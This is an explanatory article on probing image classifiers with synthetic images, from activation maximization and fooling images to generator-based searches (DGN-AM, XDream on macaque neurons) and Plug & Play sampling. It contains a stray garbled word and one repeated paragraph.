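# Probing image classifiers by sampling in the latent space of generative models

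## How synthetic images can show what a classifier has learned

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its labels match those that people gave to a large set of photographs, but these numbers are hard to interpret. One way to gather evidence about what the classifier has learned is to keep these numbers fixed, pick one part of the network, and search for pictures that make that part respond strongly. In latent-space methods, a second network, trained to generate images, produces each picture from a short list of numbers, and the search varies that list. These methods grew out of attempts to fix the failures of a simpler one, which changes the pixels directly.

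### Units, logits and gradients

Much of the early work used a single classifier, CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. CaffeNet was trained on a part of ImageNet with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes its architecture as five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

A convolutional layer has a set of small filters. Each filter slides over the image, and at every position it multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights and sums the products. A function called ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs, and the next layer applies its own filters to these maps. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small window. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from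 the entire previous layer. A unit is any of these computing elements, and its activation, written a(x), is the number it outputs for an image x.

CaffeNet's last layer has one unit per class. The raw outputs of these 1,000 units are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes.

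For any unit, one can also compute the gradient ∂a/∂x, which has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training to work out how to change the weights, computes this gradient in one backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) interprets the gradient of a class score as the weights of a linear function of the pixels that approximates the score near a given image. Large entries mark pixels where a small change affects the score most.

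### Activation maximization

If the gradient gives the direction in which a unit's activation rises, one can take a small step that way, recompute the gradient and step again. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this search under the name activation maximization. The aim is

x* = argmax a(x)

and the search approaches it by gradient ascent:

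x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. It is training with the roles exchanged, since here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Erhan and colleagues also held the norm of x, its overall magnitude, at a constant value. Some such limit is necessary: the response of a first-layer unit is linear in the input, and it would grow forever if the pixel values could.

Their networks were small and had learned without labels, some from handwritten digits and some from 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. They started from random pixels and rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the data. For units in the third layer, this produced shapes like incomplete digits or corners. Surprisingly, nine different random starts mostly led to the same image, which suggested that a single pattern might summarize what a unit responds to. But on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches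 no longer converged on a single image.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classifiers, by their own account for the first time. Labels made it easier to use, because each unit in the last layer already corresponds to a named class. They maximized a class's logit rather than its softmax probability, because a search can also raise the probability by lowering the logits of other classes, and maximizing the probability produced less clear images. However, maximizing the softmax probability or its logarithm is better for learning what distinguishes a unit from those for similar classes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image made for the "hartebeest" logit will probably excite the "impala" unit too, because the two antelopes look alike.

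One way to study what a unit in a classifier responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that excite the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, similarly worked from real images, and covered up parts of a scene to find out which parts mattered to the classification. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give three reasons to synthesize images as well. First, the photграфs method needs images similar to the training data, and an outside investigator may not know what those were. Second, even a large collection covers very little of the space of possible images, so the most informative ones may be missing from it. Third, a photograph contains many things at once. If a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower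 on grass, we can't tell from that photograph whether the grass contributes. Grass in an image synthesized from scratch to excite the unit is better evidence that it does.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of the second reason. It describes a channel (the map of a single filter) in CaffeNet's fifth layer that responded most strongly to dogs' faces. None of the nine training images that activated the channel most contained flowers. Yet it also responded to the flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam, and its synthetic images showed some trace of this response.

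### Fooling images

Without added constraints, gradient ascent on a large classifier produces images that look something like coloured static, which the classifier labels as a dog or a lawn mower with near certainty. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) named images fooling images if people cannot recognize them but a classifier assigns them to a class with high confidence.

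"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" used both gradient ascent and artificial evolution, which mutates images at random and keeps the highest-scoring ones for each class. On a digit classifier, every run produced unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. Evolving individual pixels worked less well on an ImageNet classifier. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, though 45 classes had images at 99% or more. The median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations when evolution instead mutated small formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position and favour symmetry and repetition.

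Nguyen and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that a classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. Training places boundaries between classes that divide the entire space of possible images, including the vast regions where no photograph lies. The region assigned to "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the region that pictures of starfish occupy, and an image deep inside it can get high confidence without resembling a starfish. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes such networks as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images they learned from. A model that also captured p(x), the probability of the image itself, could discount improbable images. In 2014 no such model coped well with images as large and varied as ImageNet's, so Nguyen and colleagues could not test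 this remedy.

Retraining a classifier with fooling images as an added class tests whether it can learn to reject them. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, and evolution kept finding new fooling images. For ImageNet, the median confidence in evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after retraining. Much of that drop may have come from the network learning to recognize images made with a particular kind of formula, because it also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made that way into the fooling class.

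Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why gradient ascent produces images that look like static. In the first layer, filters for coarse edges had average activations about 17 times those of filters for fine edges. Later units that combine the two may have larger weights on the fine filters to balance them. During backpropagation, those same weights would multiply the gradient, so each step of the ascent would add too much fine detail.

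Many evolved fooling images contain features of the target class, such as the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, or red stitching on white for a baseball. The images therefore carry information about the classifier, but it is difficult to get the search to show it in a form that people can interpret.

### Hand-made priors

The usual remedy is a prior: anything that favours some images over others before the classifier comes into it. In the simplest form a penalty R(x) enters the objective,

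x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

and R is large for images that look unnatural. (One can take R(x) as minus the logarithm of an image's probability, a reading on which the later sampling methods build.) Yosinski and colleagues used a more flexible form, which applies a small correction r after each step: x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x). Each of the common priors came in to repair a particular fault.

- L2 decay shrinks every pixel value a little at each step, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate. Simonyan and colleagues used the equivalent penalty, and parts of objects became visible, dog faces and fox ears among them.
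- Gaussian blur removes the fine static. It removes sharp edges too, and the images come out soft.
- Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalizing the sum also smooths the image, but it leaves strong edges in place.
- Jitter shifts the image by a random amount during the search, so a pattern has to excite the unit at several positions and not just at one exact alignment. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit it to Google's "inceptionism" pictures and report sharper, more vivid results.
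- Clipping sets pixels to zero if they are faint or add little to the activation. Without it, pixels all over the image drift into some pattern, because almost every one of them can contribute a little.
- Mean-image initialization replaces the random start with an average of several similar training photographs, which supplies a natural colour scheme and a rough layout.

Researchers set the strengths of these priors by eye. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations and kept four that gave recognizable images in complementary styles. This is a reasonable way to get legible pictures, but it lets a researcher's idea of what a gorilla should look like influence the picture of what the "gorilla" unit responds to.

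### Fragments and facets

Even with good settings, the images still repeat fragments without assembling them. An image may show several ostrich heads and no body, or patches of shiny green skin instead of one bell pepper. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, trace this to the gradient, which mixes changes that strengthen the ostrich already in the picture with changes that start a new one somewhere else. The search cannot separate the two. They reduced the duplication by starting with a heavily smoothed image, which tends to contain a single centred blob, and then updating the middle more than the edges.

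The fragments in a synthetic image may come from the classifier or from the search that produced the image. The 2014 work on fooling images attributed them to the classifier. Removing repeated elements from an image often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly, so the researchers concluded that these networks learn local features more than the overall structure of objects. Two years later, the same three researchers used better priors, got images with coherent scenes, and concluded the opposite. This reversal seems to me only partly justified, because their search started from an average of real photographs, which already supplied a layout.

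The evidence only partly supports that reversal, because a search that starts from an average of real photographs already has a layout. However, the search often produced an object that didn't follow the outlines in the average and was a different size, so the classifier was contributing more than surface texture.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, found that plain ascent on pixels still ends in high-frequency noise in later networks. They instead optimized the strengths of the waves that add up to an image, and tested this on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design without sliding filters. The images for the class units had recognizable colours and textures. But those from MobileNet, the smallest of the four, still showed clusters of repeated ladybugs and butterflies, and those from the transformer were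 diffuse, with no clear outlines.

The other fault is that the images lack variety. A unit for "grocery store" has to respond to rows of fruit, a cashier at a till and a shopfront seen from the car park. Each distinct kind of image that activates the same unit is called a facet. Gradient ascent from different random starts tends to produce only one facet, or a muddled mix of several.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* addresses this by varying the image from which the search starts. For each class, it records the activations that the roughly 1,300 training images produce in CaffeNet's second-to-last layer. It groups the images into ten clusters by the similarity of those activations, averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and starts one search from each average. For "bell pepper", this produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, several yellow ones, and green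 ones on the plant. Some of the "grocery store" pictures scored higher as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store".

The search does not always end at an image similar to its starting point. Searches that began from a stuffed pepper ended at a whole one, and for some units in the hidden layers, searches from starting points as different as a photocopier and a truck both ended at a yellow dog. The classifier may never have connected stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common that the search reaches them from almost any starting point. The images cannot show which explanation is correct. The procedure also needs a set of real images to cluster, so it loses one of the advantages of synthesis.

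### From pixels to a generator

Yosinski and colleagues suggested in 2015 that the priors were too weak, and that a learned model of natural images might reveal much more of what a classifier has learned. Networks that generate images made this practical.

A generator is a network that takes a vector of numbers and outputs an image, the reverse of what a classifier does. The vector is called the latent code, written h, and the image is G(h). The code is much shorter than the image. One common kind has 4,096 numbers, while a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has more than 150,000.

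The decoder of an autoencoder can serve as a generator. An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together, in which the encoder turns an image into a code and the decoder learns to turn the code back into an image as close as possible to the original. The encoder can also be an existing classifier with frozen weights, so that only the decoder is trained. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders of this kind and could recover the colours and rough contours of a photograph even from the predicted class probabilities.

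A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used in 2016 was trained by combining this adversarial objective with an autoencoder's objective of accurate reconstruction.

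With a trained generator in place, the search moves from pixels to codes:

h* = argmax a(G(h))

The gradient now runs from the unit back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code h, while both networks stay fixed. A small change to one number in h can alter many pixels together, whereas a step in pixel space changes each pixel separately. The search can reach only images that the generator can produce, which excludes most of the static but also any other image outside that set, no matter how strongly the unit would respond to it.

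## Searching a generator's latent space for the image a unit prefers

Nguyen and colleagues called their version of this search Deep Generator Network Activation Maximization, or DGN-AM. They used generators that Dosovitskiy and Brox had already published, rather than training their own. These generators turn the activations in one of CaffeNet's layers back into an image, and how they learned to do this explains much of what DGN-AM does well or badly.

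### Training a generator to invert a classifier

The generator that worked best inverts fc6, the first of CaffeNet's three fully connected layers. Its latent code is a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each unit in that layer. Four networks take part in the training:

- The encoder E is CaffeNet cut off after fc6. It turns a photograph x into a code, and its weights stay frozen.
- The generator G turns the code back into an image. It has three fully connected layers and nine upconvolutional ones, which resemble convolutional layers but build up larger maps from smaller ones.
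- The comparator C is CaffeNet up to its last pooling layer, also frozen.
- The discriminator D has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones.

Only G and D change during training. G is trained to reduce three losses at once for each photograph x. The pixel loss is the difference between the colour values of G(E(x)) and x. The feature loss is the difference between C(G(E(x))) and C(x), which represent the shapes and textures that CaffeNet's filters detect. The adversarial loss is high when D correctly identifies G's image as generated. An fc6 code does not record the exact position of every edge in the photograph, so a generator trained on the pixel loss alone would do best by averaging over the possibilities, which produces a blurred image. The other two losses penalise blur, because a blurred image has different features from the photograph and D can easily identify it as generated.

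The result is close to a generative model, but there is no natural way to draw a new code at random, and the generator assigns no probability to an image. An ordinary GAN takes its codes from a simple, known distribution during training, so drawing a new code from that distribution later gives a typical image. Here the codes came from photographs, and nothing in the training fixed how they are distributed.

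This looseness also helps when probing a unit. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes the fc6 generator as more expressive than a conventional GAN, because codes unlike those of any photograph still produce images. These images can combine contours, spots, colours and textures without forming any particular object. If a unit responds to such a pattern, the search might find it.

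### One step of the search

With the generator trained, DGN-AM looks for

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

where ‖h‖ is the overall magnitude of the code and λ = 0.005 sets the strength of the penalty on it. (The 2016 paper writes the code as y and the activation as Φ_h.) The penalty is weak. Nguyen and colleagues got a larger improvement from a second constraint. They ran validation photographs through the encoder, measured how much each of the 4,096 activations varied, and clipped each number in the code to the range from zero to three standard deviations. The lower limit is zero because the ReLU function never outputs a negative number. The upper limit stops the search from pushing a number to values that photographs rarely produce, where the generator has had little training.

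Clipping limits each number in the code separately, so a code can stay within every limit and still combine activations that never occur together in a photograph. The Plug and Play method later replaced this crude prior with one learned from the codes of real images.

Suppose the target is CaffeNet's "candle" unit. The search starts from a random code. In the forward pass, the generator G turns the code into an image, and CaffeNet computes the "candle" logit for that image.

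The backward pass starts at that logit. Backpropagation through CaffeNet gives ∂a/∂x, where a search in pixel space would stop. DGN-AM carries on through the generator:

∂a/∂h = (∂G/∂h)ᵀ ∂a/∂x

The term ∂G/∂h is a table of how much each colour value changes with each number in the code. For each number in the code, the product adds up the effects on the "candle" logit of all the pixel changes that changing the number would cause. A pattern of static that would excite the unit contributes nothing to the sum if no small change to the code could produce it.

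The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues writes the update as

h ← h + ε₁ ∂a/∂h − ε₂ ∂R/∂h

where R is the penalty on the code and ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes. The generator then draws an image from the new code, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers chose the step size, the number of steps and λ by trying random combinations and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. Their judgement of what looks right therefore still influences the result, as it did with hand-made priors. They also found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded and how recognizable its image was, so a clear picture of a candle is not evidence that the unit responds to it more strongly than to a murky one.

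### Why fc6 codes work best

Nguyen and colleagues compared four generators, which inverted CaffeNet's convolutional layers 3 and 5 and its fully connected layers 6 and 7. Codes from the convolutional layers typically gave images full of repeated fragments, much like those from pixel-space searches. Codes from the fully connected layers gave far more coherent scenes, and layer 6 (fc6) gave the best.

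Activation maximization works better with fc6 codes than with layer-3 codes, even though generators that invert earlier layers reconstruct photographs more faithfully because those layers keep more detail. In reconstruction, the code comes from a real photograph, so its parts already fit together, but activation maximization has to build the whole code from scratch. Each number in a layer-3 code describes one small patch, and the search adjusts the patches separately, so nothing determines whether the image should contain one robin or four. Every fc6 unit takes input from all over the image, so the code can represent the number, size and position of objects. When the search changes that information, pixels across the whole image change to match.

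The researchers' second possible reason is that convolutional codes contain many more numbers and are harder to search. Both reasons could be true, and the comparison doesn't separate them because moving to a fully connected layer lets each unit draw on more of the image and also shortens the code.

Images made with the fc6 generator often show a single object in natural colours, such as a table lamp with its base and shade. Nguyen and colleagues took this as further evidence that even the last layer of a classifier captures the overall structure of objects. The layout did not come from an average of real photographs this time, but it might have come from the generator. They addressed this possibility by training classifiers on altered photographs.

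They also checked whether the generator was copying its training photographs. For each of a set of synthetic images, they looked up the closest training photograph of the same class, measuring distance in pixels and in each of CaffeNet's eight layers, and found no sign of copying.

### Other classifiers

A researcher studying many classifiers would like to train one generator for all of them. The first test used an AlexNet network that others had trained on 2.5 million photographs to recognize 205 kinds of place, with 50.1% accuracy. The ImageNet generator produced good images of the network's classes, even though ImageNet pictures mostly centre on objects and the network's training photographs show scenes. The generator therefore doesn't need to learn from the target's weights or from the same kind of photograph.

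The images were recognizable but less sharp for a network that assigns video clips to 101 human activities by examining each frame separately. This network differed from CaffeNet in both its heavily modified architecture and its training data, which was full of people in action, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered.

In a comparison of three classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, image quality was best for CaffeNet, lower for GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, and lowest for ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and connections that skip some of them. But GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 classify images very well, with the correct label among their first five guesses 88.9% and 93.3% of the time, respectively. Their worse images are therefore poor evidence that they learned less about what objects look like. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that quality falls either because the target's architecture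 differs more from the encoder's or because the gradient deteriorates as it passes back through so many layers. In either case, one can't compare two architectures by comparing their images. Training a new generator for each target might help, but it takes a lot of computation.

Within a single architecture, image quality depends on what the network has learned. The researchers trained CaffeNet on 10%, 25% and 100% of the ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on new photographs was 20.2%, 31.5% and 57.4%, and the images from the two poorly trained versions were worse, though still recognizable. The researchers also made images at intervals during training. Early images made for the "swimming trunks" unit showed people against a blue ocean, and the trunks themselves appeared only after about 300,000 training steps. An image can therefore show that a classifier relies on the background, at least within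 one architecture.

The most convincing use of the method in the 2016 work was on a video classifier. Nguyen and colleagues synthesized 160-frame clips for each of the classifier's 101 activities, and consecutive frames did not form smooth movement. This suggested that the network ignores the order of frames. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the classification hardly changed, which supported the hypothesis. This test did not use the generator, so the synthetic images only had to suggest the hypothesis.

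### Hidden units and faces

Hidden units have no class names to check an image against, so Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM's images for units throughout CaffeNet with those from their earlier method, which starts from averages of photographs. The two sets of images often indicated that a unit detects the same feature, and DGN-AM's colours and textures looked more realistic.

The exceptions were units that respond to human or animal faces, for which DGN-AM produced poor images. CaffeNet has several such units in its middle layers. An image from one of them may be muddled because the generator renders faces poorly, so it doesn't show that the unit detects only a vague texture.

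The researchers compared their synthetic images for the Places network with results from another method, in which parts of real photographs are covered up to find the regions that excite a unit, and people then describe those regions. For units in the fifth layer, the synthetic images led to the same descriptions. They also added to the description of one unit, which people had labelled a detector of television screens, by showing people on television. For units in the fully connected hidden layers, though, the images seemed to blend several objects, and it is hard to say what such a unit detects.

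### Too little variety

DGN-AM often produced similar images from different random codes. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compare DGN-AM's images for each unit with the nine validation photographs that activate the unit most, and find that the two sets look alike. A unit may also respond to many other kinds of image that appear in neither set.

The images for some classes also lack a complete object. Those for dog breeds often show patches of fur rather than a whole dog. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were responsible. Standard views of the whole object made up 49% of the photographs of bramblings (a kind of finch) and 31% of those of table lamps, two classes that gave tidy images, but only 2% for school buses and 3% for tabby cats. To test this, they took five classes with few standard views, moved those views into five new classes, and trained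 a new network on all 1,005 classes. The images for the new classes showed entire buses with wheels and windows, and standing terriers. Those for the classes with the remaining photographs still showed partial views. For these classes, the missing objects seem to result more from the variety of the training photographs than from a failure of the search.

One way to bring out more facets is to excite two units at once. Simply adding their activations doesn't work well, because the search concentrates on whichever unit is easier to excite. If "bell pepper" is easier than "candle", the image contains only a pepper. The researchers therefore also penalized the difference between the two activations:

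h* = argmax [a₁(G(h)) + a₂(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ − γ‖a₁(G(h)) − a₂(G(h))‖]

where γ sets the strength of the new penalty. "American lobster" with "candles" gave people eating lobster from a plate, and "prison" with "candles" gave the outside of a prison at night. Other pairs gave a brambling on a dining table and a brambling with a gazelle's horns. The lobster dinner is plausibly a facet of the "lobster" unit that the plain search had missed. The horned bird is more likely a by-product of asking for two things at once, and the method has no way to tell these cases apart.

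### Search without gradients

Every step of DGN-AM needs the gradient, so the researcher must have the target network's weights. A classifier on someone else's server may return only its scores. A neuron in a brain provides even less information, because it responds with a few electrical pulses (spikes) that vary each time the same image appears.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, kept the same fc6 generator and replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm. Their method, XDream, starts from 40 codes whose images are random grey textures, and each generation goes as follows:

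1. The generator draws an image from each code. A monkey looks at a fixed point on a screen while each image appears for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank of 100 to 200 milliseconds.
2. An electrode records the neuron's spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears. Subtracting the background rate gives the code's score.
3. The ten codes with the highest scores pass unchanged into the next generation.
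4. The algorithm makes 30 new codes. Each has two parents, drawn at random with better odds for higher scores, and takes about three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other. Every number then has a one in four chance of a small random change.

The loop ran for one to three hours, and up to 250 generations, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the point.

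Searching the latent space without a gradient is easier than its 4,096 dimensions suggest. Wang and Ponce (2026) report in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* that about 500 dimensions are enough to capture the variation in the generator's images. Changes in the remaining directions have little effect on the picture.

In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the method on artificial units, which let them compare its results with a very large set of photographs. They limited the search to 10,000 images per unit, in 500 generations of 20. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit, the best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs gave an activation of 30.67, the best of all 1.4 million gave 40.55, and the evolved image gave 72.42. The best photographs were of goldfish, so the search had found the right kind of image.

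The same generator worked for units in five other ImageNet architectures, one of them with 269 layers, and in a Places network. In almost every layer that Xiao and Kreiman tested, evolved images tended to activate units more strongly than the best of the 1.4 million photographs. The exceptions were the early layers of two networks from the Inception family. These results are compatible with the loss of quality that DGN-AM showed on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, because Xiao and Kreiman measured activation, whereas Nguyen and colleagues judged how the images looked and had found the two to be unrelated. A generator can evidently excite units in an unfamiliar architecture without producing images that people can interpret.

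Neurons are noisy, so Xiao and Kreiman also added noise to the artificial units. They treated each activation as the average rate of a random process, with about 20 spikes for a good image. XDream's images still beat random photographs in most layers, but not reliably in CaffeNet's last layer, where units are most selective. With more noise, at only five spikes for a good image, XDream found images better than any photograph for around half of the units in every layer tested except the last.

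The choice of search algorithm depends on this noise. One alternative to the genetic algorithm makes small changes to a code and estimates the gradient from the differences in response. Without noise, it did better than the genetic algorithm in CaffeNet's fully connected layers and worse in the convolutional ones. With noise, it did worse in every layer and often failed altogether, presumably because random variation obscured such small differences.

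### Evolved images in the macaque visual cortex

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, recording from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to complex shapes such as faces. They showed reference images, mostly photographs, alongside the evolving images to check whether the neurons were simply becoming more or less responsive over the session.

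Responses to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 experiments. The average increase over an experiment ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across monkeys. Responses to the reference images stayed roughly level, with average changes between −11 and +9 spikes per second.

Ponce and colleagues then compared each recording site's highest response to an evolved image with its highest response to a reference image. The difference was significant in 25 of the 46 experiments, and in 24 of those the evolved image produced the higher response. The larger reference set had only 2,550 images, and the 1.4 million used for the artificial units would take far too long to show to a monkey. The experiments therefore show that evolution finds images that produce stronger responses than those in a hand-picked collection, but some photograph outside the collection might do as well.

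In the first experiment on one neuron, its response to the evolving images rose by about 52 spikes per second, while its response to the reference images fell by about 16. On three separate runs, the search ended at a brown object topped by a smaller, rounder pink or brown region with a few dark spots. Two days after the first run, the researchers showed the neuron 2,550 natural images and the best image from each generation. Five of the ten natural images with the strongest responses showed the head and torso of a monkey, which fits the evolved shape fairly well. Images from later generations still gave stronger responses than images from earlier ones. The algorithm selects for high scores, which can be due to luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the results of this second test because the responses were averages over 10 to 12 presentations.

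At another site, natural images evoked slightly stronger responses than evolved ones, by about four spikes per second. The best natural image showed a member of the animal-care staff, whom the monkey saw every day, in a protective mask and gown. The evolved images looked somewhat like this person. The search was not designed to look for masks, and the generator was trained on ImageNet, so the resemblance is good evidence that the neuron's responses guided the image.

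Many of the evolved images did not look like anything in particular. To find out whether they were still informative, Ponce and colleagues used them to predict responses to new photographs. They computed the fc6 code of an evolved image and picked photographs with very similar, moderately similar and very different codes. In recordings from three monkeys, the response fell at each step away from the evolved image, by a median of 6 to 21 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. The median correlation between the codes of the closest photographs and that of the evolved image was only 0.36. The evolved images themselves produced the strongest responses.

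Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) are known to respond to edges at particular angles, which researchers can measure with simple striped patterns and compare with the evolved images. In six V1 experiments, the angles that dominated the relevant part of the evolved image had an average correlation of 0.59 with the neuron's measured preferences, compared with 0.01 for shuffled pairs.

Some images also contained a patch of the same shape to the right of centre. It appeared for different neurons and in simulations with no neuron, so Ponce and colleagues attributed it to a flaw in the generator and disregarded it. They could do so because the patch was always in the same place, whereas a flaw that changed with the code would have been much harder to notice.

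To avoid the time limits of live recording, researchers can first fit a model that predicts the brain's response to an image, then search for images that excite the model. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* did this for the human amygdala, a region involved in emotion, using the same kind of generator and an evolutionary search. The model can score any number of images, but its errors may lead the search to images that wouldn't excite the brain, so the images need testing in people.

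### Whether the search has reached a peak

A strong response does not show that the search has found the strongest one possible. In later experiments with two monkeys, Wang and Ponce used a more efficient evolutionary algorithm, which learns from each generation which combinations of changes tend to help. They counted a run as successful if the neuron's response ended significantly above its starting level. With the fc6 generator, all 10 runs succeeded in V1, 37 of 38 in V4 (an intermediate area), and 67 of 106 in the posterior part of IT. Successful runs also took longer in later visual areas, needing about 10 generations to reach 80% of the final increase in V1, 14 in V4 and 22 in IT. Searches are therefore most likely to fail or stop too early in IT, where researchers know least about what neurons respond to.

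Wang and Ponce also tested whether a search had ended at a peak. Using a second generator, BigGAN, they moved away from the final code in 10 to 20 perpendicular directions and recorded the neuron's response along each. If the search has reached a peak, the response should fall on both sides of the final code. After runs that had strongly raised the firing rate, 52% of the 342 directions that affected the neuron showed this bell-shaped response, and 12% showed a steady rise. After weak runs, only 25% of 103 directions showed a bell shape, and 36% showed a steady rise. Where the response rises steadily, the final image shows a direction in which the response increases, and the neuron may respond best to something further along it.

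Even when the search finds a true peak, the unit may have others. When Xiao and Kreiman ran XDream ten times on the same artificial unit, the final activations typically varied by less than 10%, but the images differed. They then blended the codes of two such images. In CaffeNet's fully connected layers, the image halfway between them excited the unit less than either original did. The two images might lie on separate peaks, or on a single curved ridge that the straight line between them doesn't follow. The final images alone don't show which is the case, or which features the unit's response depends on and which can vary without much effect. Xiao and Kreiman suggest also examining the thousands of weaker images scored during the search, because these cover the unit's responses much more densely than the single best image does.

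## From search to sampling: combining a prior, a classifier and noise

Sampling draws images at random, each kind in proportion to its probability under some model of images with a given label. Samples for "bell pepper", for example, would include red, green and sliced peppers in these proportions. A search for images that produce strong classifier responses does not show how common each kind is, even when it is repeated from many starting points.

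In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) worked out what activation maximization needs in order to sample. The resulting family of methods, PPGN, adds a prior term, a classifier term and random noise at every step.

### The product of a prior and a classifier

Bayes' rule combines p(x), the probability of the image itself, with the classifier's p(y|x) to give the probability of an image among those with the label y:

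p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y)

For a fixed label, p(y) is the same for every image, so

p(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". An image needs a reasonable value of both factors. A fooling image has p(y|x) close to one but a negligible p(x). A good photograph of a lawn mower has a respectable p(x), but its p(y|x) for "bell pepper" is tiny. The two factors can come from networks with separate training, and a researcher can replace either without touching the other, hence "plug and play". A classifier in this role is a condition network. The product matches the real distribution of labelled photographs only if both factors are right.

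An energy function E(x) is a convenient way to write such a model. It gives low values to probable images:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible image, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum for large colour images. But Z is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient of the log probability, which is −∇E(x). This gradient is called the score, and it points in the direction that increases the image's probability fastest.

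For a prior and a classifier together, the energy is

E(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

Multiplying probabilities means adding energies, and therefore adding their gradients. A sampler can compute the gradients of the prior and the classifier separately and step along their weighted sum. Classifier guidance in diffusion models later used the same split.

Nguyen and colleagues keep the label fixed while the image changes. A sampler could in principle change both, but few images plausibly belong to two classes, so a chain that moves in small steps would rarely move from one class to another.

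### Markov chains and Langevin dynamics

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a way to sample from a distribution that can't be sampled directly. A chain starts at some image and repeatedly changes it at random, with each change depending only on the current image. If the rule for making changes is suitable, the share of time the chain spends in any group of images eventually matches that group's probability. Mixing is how quickly the chain moves between different kinds of sample, and a chain that mixes slowly may spend thousands of steps on images of the same red pepper.

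The supplementary materials to the PPGN paper start from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which in its simplest form works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the current image x to get a proposal x′.
2. Compute the ratio α = p(x′)/p(x).
3. If α is at least one, move to x′. Otherwise move with probability α, and stay at x if the move fails.

If a proposal is a fifth as probable as the current image, the method accepts it one time in five. It mixes slowly because its steps are small and have no consistent direction.

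Langevin dynamics adds a step along the score:

x ← x + (σ²/2) ∇log p(x) + N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) is fresh random noise with mean zero and variance σ², drawn separately for every number in x. The gradient pulls the chain towards a peak while the noise scatters it, and the two balance at the right distribution only if the variance of the noise is twice the step size, which here is σ²/2. With too little noise the samples crowd around the peaks, and with too much they spread out too far.

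Even with matching noise, the balance is exact only for infinitely small steps. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) corrects the error from larger steps by applying an accept/reject test like the one above to each Langevin step. The formula for α is slightly longer, because a step from x to x′ and the step back are no longer equally likely.

### Dropping the test and separating the multipliers

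The PPGN sampler skips this test and accepts every step. The test requires the energies of both images, even though Z cancels in the ratio α, and PPGN's learned priors supply only an estimate of the score, obtained from a network trying to denoise or reconstruct its input. Nguyen and colleagues call the resulting sampler MALA-approx. They argue that the acceptance probability approaches one as the steps get smaller, and they report reasonable samples even at moderate step sizes.

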